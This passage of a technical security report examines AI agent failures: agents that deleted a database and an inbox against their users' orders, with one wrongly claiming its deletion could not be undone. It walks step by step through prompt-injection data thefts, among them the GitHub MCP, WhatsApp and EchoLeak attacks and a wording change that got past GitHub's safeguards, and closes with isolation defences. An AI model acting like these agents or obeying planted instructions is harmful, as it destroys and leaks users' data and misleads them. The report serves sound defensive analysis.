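When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing. Fortune (2025) reports this as an admission. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match the actual causes. The technology news site The Stack reports that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot reconstruct why the agent wrote the command.

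The agent then told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a Replit project to a saved checkpoint, could not restore the database. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could restore with a few clicks. SaaStr blames the wrong answer on the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began giving applications separate databases for development and production. The agent now works on the development database by default, so the same command would not reach live records. Replit keeps a restorable history of both databases. Masad also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it amounts to a true code freeze.

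### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email account to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that she ran on a computer at home. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting messages without waiting. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut the program down.

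Yue's explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the host replaces the older text with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction to wait was lost while the agent still had access to her mail.

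Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but that inbox never filled the model's context, so the trial could not have exposed the fault. Compaction may not be the only cause. Yue had earlier removed instructions to be proactive from the agent's configuration files, and she said she might have missed some.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that a speaker at Mobile World Congress, a technology trade fair, said it had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Many mail services keep deleted messages in a bin for some weeks, so even the figure of 200 may overstate what Yue lost for good.

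Other accidents have been reported in less detail. Vanlightly, who writes about data systems, mentions that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out. According to a headline listed beside CrankyBear's *Hacker Inserts Malicious Command into Amazon's AI Coding Assistant 'Q'*, Kiro, another Amazon coding agent, caused a 13-hour AWS outage in China. This is not a confirmed case of deletion, because a headline is not enough to establish what Kiro did and an outage can happen without data loss.

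### A prohibition in the prompt is not a permission check

Lemkin and Yue had both forbidden what their agents did. A sentence in the prompt can make the model less likely to write a destructive call, but it can't block a call the model writes anyway. Replit's agent broke Lemkin's freeze despite repeated warnings. In Yue's case, the warning had probably dropped out of the context. The Amazon attacker wrote the prompt, so there would have been no warning to overcome.

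Software outside the model checks permissions after the model has finished writing. If the booking company's key had no right to delete customers, the database would reject the `DELETE` statement whatever the ticket contained, even if the model had lost or ignored the company's instructions. But the check cannot distinguish a deletion the company wants from one it doesn't when the key permits both, and the cascade example shows that a permission can allow more than its wording suggests.

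After the deletion, OpenClaw's agent apologised to Yue and wrote a rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule is only text that the model reads, and it doesn't restrict the program's ability to delete mail.

### Whether these were ordinary operator errors

Operator error seems to explain some, but not all, of what happened in these incidents. The Stack more or less blamed it for the Replit case, calling "production" a grand term for a hastily built pet project and pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide clearly stated that rollback covers database changes. Yue described her own case as a rookie mistake. The Amazon attack began with a token that had overly broad permissions and an automatic build of strangers' code, both familiar faults in software projects that don't involve AI.

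This account of the causes is largely right. Administrators kept test data apart from live data long before agents existed, and the separate databases that Replit introduced would also have protected Lemkin from a careless human colleague. But Replit, as an operator, was at fault along with the customer. It had chosen the shared database, and Masad wrote that such a deletion should never be possible.

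An ordinary script with the same credentials can empty an inbox as quickly as an agent can, but it runs commands that someone wrote beforehand and could have reviewed. The agent that deleted Lemkin's database wrote the command itself in the middle of a task, without being asked, and ran it before he could object.

Broad access also increases the damage an agent can do. A script for clearing old files needs access only to those files, but people give a general-purpose agent access to whatever its next task might require, which is often everything they can reach themselves. The Amazon attacker relied on this by instructing a single agent to delete both local files and cloud resources.

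Agents also improvise when blocked. A script usually stops when it hits an error, whereas an agent reads the error and looks for another way. Much of agents' usefulness comes from this, but it also led Claude to work around access restrictions in some of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Operators cannot anticipate and forbid every such workaround.

Advice to give clearer instructions is therefore the least convincing form of the operator-error view. Lemkin's and Yue's instructions were clear, and a human assistant would probably have followed them. Their mistake was to rely on instructions where they needed a technical limit, and the products they used made that mistake easy. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California who discussed Yue's case at Mobile World Congress, called for audits that trace what an agent did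 and who is responsible. She worries about companies blaming failures on the algorithm. After a deletion, such an audit would have to show who issued the credential, who connected the agent to live data and who decided that it could act without confirmation.

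## Sending private data out

When the booking company's agent looks up a record, the database server returns it to the host, not to the stranger who filed the ticket. To steal the record, the stranger also needs a way to get it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three ingredients that together make this kind of theft possible:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
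- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data.

The company's agent has all three, although nobody planned to combine them. The ticket server supplies untrusted content, the database server supplies private data, and the messages server provides a way to send data out. Each would be fairly harmless alone. With only the ticket server, the agent would have no private data to leak. If it could only query the database for staff, it would never read text from outsiders.

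A single tool can also supply all three. An email account contains private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. Willison blames MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources, because no vendor controls the resulting combination. The maker of the ticket server can't know that the same model also reads the bookings database.

The trifecta describes what an attack could achieve, not how likely it is to work. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent, but that claim is harder to defend now. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens risky actions without asking the user. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample, attacks could still succeed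 in up to about 4% of such scenarios. Willison wants independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

### Five outbound channels

| Channel | How it carries data | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Message or email | The agent puts the data in the text and sends it to an address that the attacker reads | A tool call |
| Public comment or pull request | The agent posts the data on a public page, and the attacker collects it later | A tool call |
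| Web address | The data form part of the address, and the website's server records the request | The agent opens the address, or the user clicks a link |
| Image | The data form part of the image's address | The application displays the agent's answer |
| Tool argument | The model copies the data into the input of a tool that the attacker runs | A tool call |

A tool meant only to read web pages can also send data out, because web addresses can contain parameters, such as the words a person typed into a search box. Requesting the address delivers those parameters to the website's server, which can log them even if it returns an error.

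A model can send data out through an image's web address without even making a tool call. Many chat applications display answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a model can add an image by writing its web address into the answer. The application then requests the image automatically. Because there is no tool call, a host that asks for approval of tool calls does not ask the user about the image.

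Clickable links can send data out the same way, but only if the user clicks. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

### Private data in a public pull request

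In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official MCP server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones. The attack went as follows:

1. The user connected Claude Desktop to his GitHub account, which gave the agent access to all his repositories.
2. The attacker filed an issue, a form of public bug report, in the public repository. Anyone on GitHub can do this.
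3. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues.
4. The agent fetched the issues, and the planted text entered the model's context.
5. The model, Claude 4 Opus, followed the text and called tools that read the private repositories.
6. The agent then opened a pull request in the public repository, with private information in the proposed change.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary. This was a researcher's demonstration with repositories set up for the purpose.

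Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls. The NSA attributes this type of leak to malicious or compromised tools, but every tool in the demonstration came from GitHub and worked as intended.

Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix the problem by changing the server. It proposes that software around the agent limit each session to one repository, so once the agent has used the public repository, the software blocks calls to any other. This would have stopped the attack at step 5. It would also stop legitimate work across two repositories, and it doesn't cover data that leaves through a different server. A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak too, though Invariant Labs, which sells the alternative, considers such permissions too rigid.

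### GitHub leaks in 2026

A similar attack worked in 2026 against GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs an agent when something happens in a repository. Levi's *GitLost*, which the security company Noma Security published in July, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation and post comments.

Levi's team filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (the file that introduces a project) from a public repository and a private one, then posted both in a public comment. GitHub had designed safeguards to prevent this, but after repeated attempts the team found a small change of wording that got past them.

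The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix. That is true of prompt injection in general, but this attack also depended on the workflow's permission to read other repositories, and withholding that permission would have prevented this leak. Noma suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web published its report. This was again a researcher's demonstration, carried out in Noma's own test organisation, and it does not show that anyone has stolen a private repository this way.

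PixelLeak, by contrast, exposed real companies' data without an attacker. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 public repositories. The images showed customers' billing records and unreleased features.

The leaks began with an ordinary request to show that a user interface change worked. GitHub lets people attach images to pull requests only in the browser, but coding agents work from the command line, so some agents published the images in public repositories and linked to them. About a third of the organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a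 week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5. The agent could not attach screenshots from a private repository, so it created a public repository to hold them. This is an *accidental* leak under this report's labels. The trifecta explains theft, but an agent with private data and a way to send it out can also leak it by mistake, without reading anything untrusted. Glow Labs did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check its count.

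### Message history sent through WhatsApp

The attack in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) used a malicious server to redirect messages sent through a legitimate one:

1. The user connected an agent in Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server, which the attacker controlled.
2. The attacker's server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it.
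3. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages.
4. The agent listed the user's chats, which brought recent messages into the model's context.
5. When the user asked it to send a message, the model replaced the recipient with the attacker's number and added the chat history to the text.
6. The user approved the call, and WhatsApp delivered the message to the attacker.

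The attack worked through the description of the attacker's tool alone. The agent never called the tool, so isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because it protects a message on its way to the recipient, and the recipient was the attacker.

Cursor asked for confirmation at step 6, so the NSA's account that the data left without the user's notice or approval is not quite right. The dialog box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what appeared to be a short greeting, with the stolen history out of view to the right.

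Even a clear warning may not help much. Willison reports on a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission to run a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic published the study and used the result to argue for automatic screening, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a malicious server. The attacker needed only the user's phone number to send them a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The agent read the message while listing chats and leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder, even after adapting the text to the format in which the WhatsApp server returns messages. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions.

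### A server that collects the conversation

The attacker can also receive data directly, as an argument to a tool on their own server. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* demonstrates this with a tool disguised as a spelling and compliance checker. Its description includes an instruction for the model to call the tool with the entire conversation as the argument whenever a chosen phrase appears.

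The user chats as usual until they type the trigger phrase. The model then copies the conversation so far into a tool call, which the client sends to the attacker's server like any other call. In the demonstration, the trigger was "thank you", which most users eventually type.

MCP's design is supposed to keep the conversation from servers, but it limits only what the host passes on, not what the model writes in a tool's arguments. A stricter schema could help in some cases, since a tool that accepts only a booking number leaves little room for a transcript. It would help less with a spelling checker, which has to accept free text.

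A more selective trigger makes the theft harder to notice. Trail of Bits, a security firm, suggests that an attacker could wait for a number in the format of a bank account or for an apparent access key. The tool would stay idle during most conversations, so a tester might see nothing wrong. If the user left it installed, it could collect data for months. The firm gives no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often.

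### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let an attacker steal data by sending the victim one email. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open a link or approve anything.

Copilot can search a user's mail and documents to answer questions. When it retrieved the attacker's email, the planted instructions entered its context along with the user's own data. Copilot then looked for sensitive information and put it into the address of an image. To get that far and to send the request, the attack had to pass four obstacles:

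| Obstacle | How the attack passed it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for prompt injection | The email's wording escaped detection |
| A filter that removed external links from answers | The answer used a form of Markdown that the filter missed |
| The need for a click | The application loaded the image automatically |
| A list of websites from which the page could load content | A Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched the attacker's address |

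The list in the last row is a content security policy, which limits where a browser may load a page's content from. It blocked the attacker's own website. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers therefore looked for a route through SharePoint and Teams, which the policy allowed. A Teams service fetches web addresses to prepare previews, so a Microsoft server sent the data out.

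Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is a researcher's demonstration, though it is often described as a real-world exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a commercial product.

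### Controlling outbound traffic

Outbound controls try to stop data from leaving even after a model has followed planted instructions. The usual ones are a list of allowed destinations, a proxy that inspects outgoing traffic, and a block on external images. Ordinary software enforces all three, so text that manipulates the model doesn't change the rules. Willison notes that for almost all the leaks he had collected, vendors' fix was to block the route by which data left. He considers this route generally the easiest of the three ingredients of such an attack to remove.

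GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how Agentic Workflows combines several such controls. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, and reaches the internet through a firewall with a list of allowed destinations. Its credentials stay outside the container. A proxy adds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the keys for MCP servers. The agent can't write to GitHub directly, so it submits proposed comments and pull requests to a queue. After the agent finishes, other software checks the type and number of these proposals, removes credentials and can strip out web addresses.

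The filter also has to cover the network that the request leaves from. In ShadowLeak, another research demonstration, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a Gmail inbox and open a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and computers might not have seen it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* dates OpenAI's fix to early August 2025.

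OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT, which limits outbound requests that could transfer sensitive data. OpenAI says the mode does not stop prompt injection, and that an injected instruction could still make an answer wrong. The company's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk, because it removes some useful functions. Willison approves of the design but infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

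### When the permitted service is the channel

A list of allowed destinations records where data may go, but not who can read it there. Willison has collected demonstrations that exploit this gap and related ones:

| Product and date of his note | What the product permitted | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images from a domain that had expired | The researchers registered the domain and read its logs |
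| Notion, September 2025 | Web searches | The agent put a client list into an address and searched for it |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A public service that records web requests | The agent opened a page there with credentials in the address |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent uploaded files with the attacker's access key |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Emails to the user's own inbox | Images in the email sent out download links when the user opened it |
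| Claude chat, July 2026 | Links on pages that Claude had already fetched | The agent spelled out private details by choosing links |

Some of these were simple mistakes, such as Salesforce's failure to remove the expired domain, which it fixed after the report. The Claude Cowork case is harder to fix because the agent needs to reach Anthropic to work. A proxy could have prevented it by checking the access key as well as the destination, and rejecting any key that did not belong to the user.

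The Claude chat case shows that an attacker can extract private data through an agent's choice of links. Claude could not open an address it had composed itself, which ruled out the usual method of adding data to the end of a URL. But it could follow links on a page it had fetched, so the researcher Ayush Paul built a page with one link for each letter. Each request conveyed one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a nine-letter name took nine requests. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

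Attackers can send private data out through a proxy meant for protection. GitHub routes external images through a proxy called Camo so that pages do not contact outside websites directly. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes how an attack called CamoLeak used Camo to get private code out of Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant. According to VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, GitHub responded by turning off all images in the chat.

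That remedy works for images because people can do without them. It isn't available for GitHub comments or WhatsApp messages, because sending them was the agent's job in the earlier demonstrations. GitHub had named public issues, comments and pull requests as possible leak channels in March 2026, four months before Levi published a demonstration of a leak through a comment. A filter can look for credentials and web addresses, but a private README may contain neither and reads like any other text that a workflow might post.

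The booking company would have the same problem. Suppose it blocked all internet access, turned off images and let the agent message only the customer who filed the ticket. The stranger filed the ticket, so the agent could still send him other customers' bookings without breaking these rules. To prevent this, the company would have to deny the agent access to those bookings while it works on his ticket.

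## Exposing one user's data to another

A tenant is one of several customers or users whose data are stored in the same service, and tenant isolation means that no tenant can reach another's data. The booking company's agent has no tenant isolation, because its single key gives access to every customer's records. Isolation can also fail without an attacker or planted text, as when a customer asks an ordinary question and software between her and the database returns an answer meant for someone else.

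### One credential for every customer

The `find_booking` tool looks up whatever booking number the model supplies, and because the key is shared, the database cannot check whose ticket prompted the query. If a customer types B-2014 instead of B-2041, the agent may give her the details of another person's trip.

PostgreSQL can prevent this with row-level security, a feature that attaches rules to a table and applies them to every query. A rule of this kind is called a policy. This one lets customers see only their own bookings:

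```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_bookings ON bookings
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
```

Before each query, the company's server stores the current customer's number in the setting `app.customer_id`. PostgreSQL then returns a row only if its `customer_id` matches. Suppose the table holds 50,000 bookings and customer 318 made three of them. While the agent works on her ticket, `SELECT * FROM bookings` returns only those three rows, even if a planted instruction told the agent to list everything.

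The policy works only under two conditions. First, the agent must not be able to change the setting. The company would therefore have to withdraw the tool that runs any SQL statement, since one statement could replace 318 with another number. Second, the connection must use a database role (the identity it runs under) that is subject to policies. PostgreSQL skips policies for superusers, for roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and normally for the table's owner, because administrators need to see every row when they make backups or repairs. Under such a role, the same query returns all 50,000 bookings.

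### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a Supabase database, which runs on PostgreSQL. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a developer who uses Cursor to list recent support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server under `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the roles involved:

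| Person | Database role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Creating the customer's own ticket and messages |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer working through Cursor | `service_role` | Running any SQL on any table |

The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker filed a ticket through the public support form and included instructions written for a model.
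2. The developer asked Cursor to show the latest tickets.
3. The agent fetched the ticket, and the instructions entered the model's context.
4. The model followed them and queried a private table, which mcp.directory, a guide to MCP servers, describes as a table of sensitive tokens.
5. The agent wrote the contents of that table into the attacker's ticket.
6. The attacker opened the ticket and read them.

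The attacker never queried the private table, the policies that applied to customers worked throughout, and the agent stayed within its permissions. A single MCP server provided all three parts of Willison's trifecta, because the database held both the private data and the untrusted text, and the agent could write its answer there.

This was a researcher's demonstration. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying that the policies stay fully in force but an MCP server may operate with higher privileges. This describes PostgreSQL correctly, but it would not reassure a customer whose records ended up in the ticket, because the role in the demonstration ignored the policies.

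Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, which reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company now recommends a read-only mode by default, in which the agent's SQL runs under a PostgreSQL user that cannot write. This would have stopped the attack at step 5, but the agent could still have read the private table at step 4 and, if it had another outbound channel, sent the contents that way.

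The company's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, and to use a development database or an anonymised copy instead. That works for a developer building an application, but the booking company's agent can't answer a question about a late refund from an anonymised copy.

If Cursor had connected under the narrower support role, the database would have refused the query for tokens. But support workers can read every customer's tickets, so planted text could still have made the agent copy one customer's complaint into another's ticket. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, reports a similar demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider filed a ticket containing instructions. When an employee ran an AI action on it, the instructions took effect with the employee's privileges and put data into the outsider's ticket.

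### The Asana exposure

A bug in Asana's own code may have exposed some of its customers' data to other users of its MCP server in 2025. Asana, which makes project management software, launched the server on 1 May and found the bug on 4 June. Lyons reports in The Register that the company warned customers about the possible exposure. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected. The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files.

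TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concludes that the platform leaked data for a month, which is better read as an upper limit. The server had been running for 34 days when Asana found the bug, but no published account establishes that the bug was there from the start or how often it returned the wrong data. According to UpGuard (2025), the exposure stayed within the MCP user's permissions. This presumably means the permissions of the user whose data leaked, since nobody has permission to open another company's projects.

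Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and then reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). The company said it "immediately took the MCP server down and resolved the issue in our code". Asana notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). It asked them to search their logs and report any data that belonged to someone else. Asana's own records may therefore not have been enough to establish who had seen which data.

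Lyons found no explanation of the coding error in Asana's incident report. The symptoms fit a missing tenant check, in which a server confirms that the caller has a valid login and then fetches a record without comparing its owner with the caller. In a database query, the check can be a single condition:

```sql
-- Returns the task to any caller with a valid login
SELECT * FROM tasks WHERE id = 2041;

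-- Returns it only if it belongs to the caller's organisation
SELECT * FROM tasks WHERE id = 2041 AND organisation_id = 77;
```

A developer who writes a hundred such queries could forget the condition in any of them. Row-level security is a useful backstop because one policy covers every query on the table. The missing check is a guess about what went wrong at Asana, however, because a faulty cache or a misdirected reply would have looked much the same from outside.

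The case does not quite fit this report's label *accidental*, because the fault was in the server and no agent had to make a harmful call. Even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have received the same wrong data.

### Shared memory and search indexes

Some agents keep notes between conversations. Suppose the booking agent saves a summary of every ticket it closes and searches these summaries when a new ticket arrives, to reuse solutions that worked before. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the summaries closest in meaning to the new ticket.

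A summary can be close in meaning to a customer's question even if it concerns someone else. If the store holds 10,000 summaries and only four concern the customer asking about a late refund, the five closest matches will probably all concern other people. The host adds them to the context, and the model may repeat a name, a hotel or a refund amount in its reply. Even correct row-level security on the bookings table does not prevent this, because the summaries are copies in a different store, where the table's policies do not apply.

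Telling the model never to mention other customers has the same weakness as Lemkin's code freeze on Replit: the model may not follow the instruction. It is safer to store the customer's number with each summary and have the search exclude other customers' summaries before ranking the rest. If the search picks the top five matches first and filters them afterwards, all five may belong to other customers and be discarded, so the search misses the customer's own four summaries. Developers may then be tempted to loosen the filter.

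Filtering an agent's notes by customer fails when one note combines many customers' data, such as a summary of fifty tickets about refunds at a particular hotel. Removing the names helps, but a date, a hotel and an unusual complaint may be enough to identify a guest.

Shared memory also lets one customer influence conversations with others. If the summary of the stranger's ticket includes instructions he planted, a later search can bring them into the agent's context while it works for someone else. This can happen even after the company has closed his ticket.

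### Answers delivered to the wrong person

A cache keeps a copy of an answer so that software does not have to fetch it again. The July 2026 version of MCP added rules for this. In Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the request's method and the parameters that affect the result identify a cached answer. The user's identity is not part of that key. Instead, the server marks each answer with a field called `cacheScope`, which has two possible values:

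- `"public"` means that the answer contains no data specific to a user. A shared gateway may give the same copy to anyone.
- `"private"` means that a cache may reuse the answer only for the same authorisation context. A different access token requires a different cache.

Marking a private answer as public can bypass every other check. Suppose the booking company offers a resource at `bookings://mine`, which returns the caller's own bookings. All customers send an identical request for it. A developer marks the answer as public, perhaps copying the setting from the list of tools, which is the same for everyone. The gateway fetches the first customer's bookings and gives the same copy to whoever asks next. If the server has declared the answer fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, this can go on for five minutes. Row-level security can't prevent it, because the later requests never reach the database.

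The rules limit the risk by covering lists and resources but not the results of tool calls, so a gateway that follows them will not cache what `find_booking` returns. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, every answer in the Python SDK is private by default and has a lifetime of zero, so a developer has to choose the unsafe setting. The specification also forbids servers from relying on `cacheScope` for access control.

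Replies can also reach the wrong client without a cache. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* describes a flaw in the TypeScript SDK involving the `id` field, which matches a reply to its request. By default, clients number their requests from zero, so two clients often use the same number. Some servers used one transport object, which handles the connection, for several clients at once. When two requests with the same number overlapped, the second overwrote the record of where to send the first reply, and one client's result went to the other. This could happen with any request, including a tool call.

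OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. Version 1.26.0 produces an error instead of silently misdirecting the reply. Servers that created a new server and transport object for each request were not affected.

### Session identifiers and handles

Earlier versions of MCP used session identifiers. Until version 1.27.2, the Python SDK looked up a session by its identifier alone, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026). An attacker with a valid login and someone else's session identifier could send requests in that person's session and, over Streamable HTTP, read the replies. The identifiers were random, so the attacker first had to find one, for instance in a log. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026) describes a related flaw in the Ruby SDK that let an attacker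 take over a victim's live message stream.

The July 2026 version removed sessions and left servers to use handles, such as the `basket_id` for a shopping basket. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the change, Alexander (2026) acknowledges that handles will appear in chat logs, copied text and prompts for other agents. Session identifiers used to travel in a header that the model didn't see. He argues that the change exposes identifiers more widely but creates no new class of flaw, and points out that established services already work this way. For example, GitHub's pull request numbers are visible to anyone who can see the page, but GitHub checks who is making each request.

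Kale (2026) writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a handle planted or read through prompt injection is a valid credential. This is true only if the server accepts the handle without checking whom it belongs to. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing the data under the handle combined with a user ID from the verified token, so that the handle doesn't work with anyone else's token.

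Such binding stops some attacks but not others:

| Situation | Does binding the handle to a user stop it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker obtains a victim's handle and uses it with his own login | Yes |
| The attacker plants his own handle, so that the victim's agent saves data where he can read it | Yes, because the victim does not own that handle |
| Planted text makes the victim's agent misuse the victim's own handle | No, because the identity is correct |
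| Every user reaches the server through one service account | No, because every handle has the same owner |

Kale's title therefore describes a faulty server more than the protocol. But the booking company would have the same fault even if its developers followed the recommendation exactly, because all its customers share one identity.

Backslash Security, a security vendor, says handles are worse than sessions, which it describes as bound to a user and checked centrally. The flaws in the Python and Ruby SDKs weaken this comparison, because neither SDK bound sessions to users. Akamai, a cloud company, gives a fairer account, saying that the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level but that developers now have to build the security boundaries themselves.

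A server without logins can't check who is making a request, so anyone who holds a handle can use it. Alexander recommends giving handles at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker would have roughly a 1 in 10²² chance of guessing a particular handle within a year. A random handle is therefore far more likely to be leaked than guessed, but a sequential booking number such as B-2041 makes neighbouring numbers easy to guess.

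### Who owns a task

In the Tasks extension, a task ID identifies a long-running job. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires these IDs to be hard to guess and lets servers use them as bearer tokens. The extension has no command for listing tasks. Now that sessions are gone, some servers can't tell which caller a task belongs to, so a list could reveal other people's task IDs.

*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the security firm Mindgard, found that the accepted proposal for the extension also required servers to check, on every task request, that the client had permission to access the task. The project's published text omits this requirement. A server could therefore follow the published text and still let anyone with a task ID read the result, answer questions on the owner's behalf or cancel the task. Mindgard considers the omission accidental and reported it to the maintainers.

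Other MCP documents partly fill the gap. The authorisation rules require servers to ensure that no data goes to unauthorised parties, though Mindgard takes that clause to be about whether a token was meant for the server. The ban on treating possession of a handle as authentication seems to cover task IDs too, since the guidance gives a workflow ID as an example of a handle. But a developer who reads only the Tasks page will learn that the ID can be used as a credential and will find no instruction to check its owner.

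Task IDs can also leak, even when they are too random to guess. Over Streamable HTTP, the client must copy the ID into a header so that load balancers can send the request to the right machine. Any gateway that logs headers will store the ID.

### Per-user tokens checked at the data source

The most direct remedy for the booking company is to replace its single key with delegated tokens. A delegated token lets the agent act for one named customer, and the system that holds the data checks it on every call. The process would work like this:

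1. The customer signs in before she files her ticket, and the company's login service issues a token that names her and the database's MCP server.
2. The host attaches the token to every call that the agent makes while it works on her ticket.
3. The MCP server verifies the token and obtains a second one for the database, also in her name. MCP forbids it to pass on the first.
4. Software in front of the database verifies the second token and sets `app.customer_id`, and the row-level policy then applies.

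None of this depends on what the model writes. If the stranger signs in and plants instructions in his ticket, the agent's queries run in his name, so it can send him only his own bookings. The token's scope may still let the agent delete those bookings.

The check can't catch a cached answer or a misdirected reply once the database has released the data, so caches, handles and stored summaries also need to be tied to the customer's identity. According to OSV, hosted clients and gateways often serve many people through a single OAuth client (the registration by which a login service recognises an application). Unless the server also records the user named in the token, it separates different applications but not users of the same application.

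Delegated tokens alone would not have stopped the Supabase attack, because a token issued to the developer would have carried the developer's access to every table. In the Atlassian demonstration, the planted instructions already ran with an individual employee's privileges. When staff use an agent to read customers' tickets, the token has to identify the customer who wrote the ticket. Few login systems are set up to let an employee act with less access than usual.

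Tickets that arrive by email are even harder, because the sender has not signed in and can forge the address. The company would have to make customers log in, which some will resent, or limit the agent to general answers until they log in.

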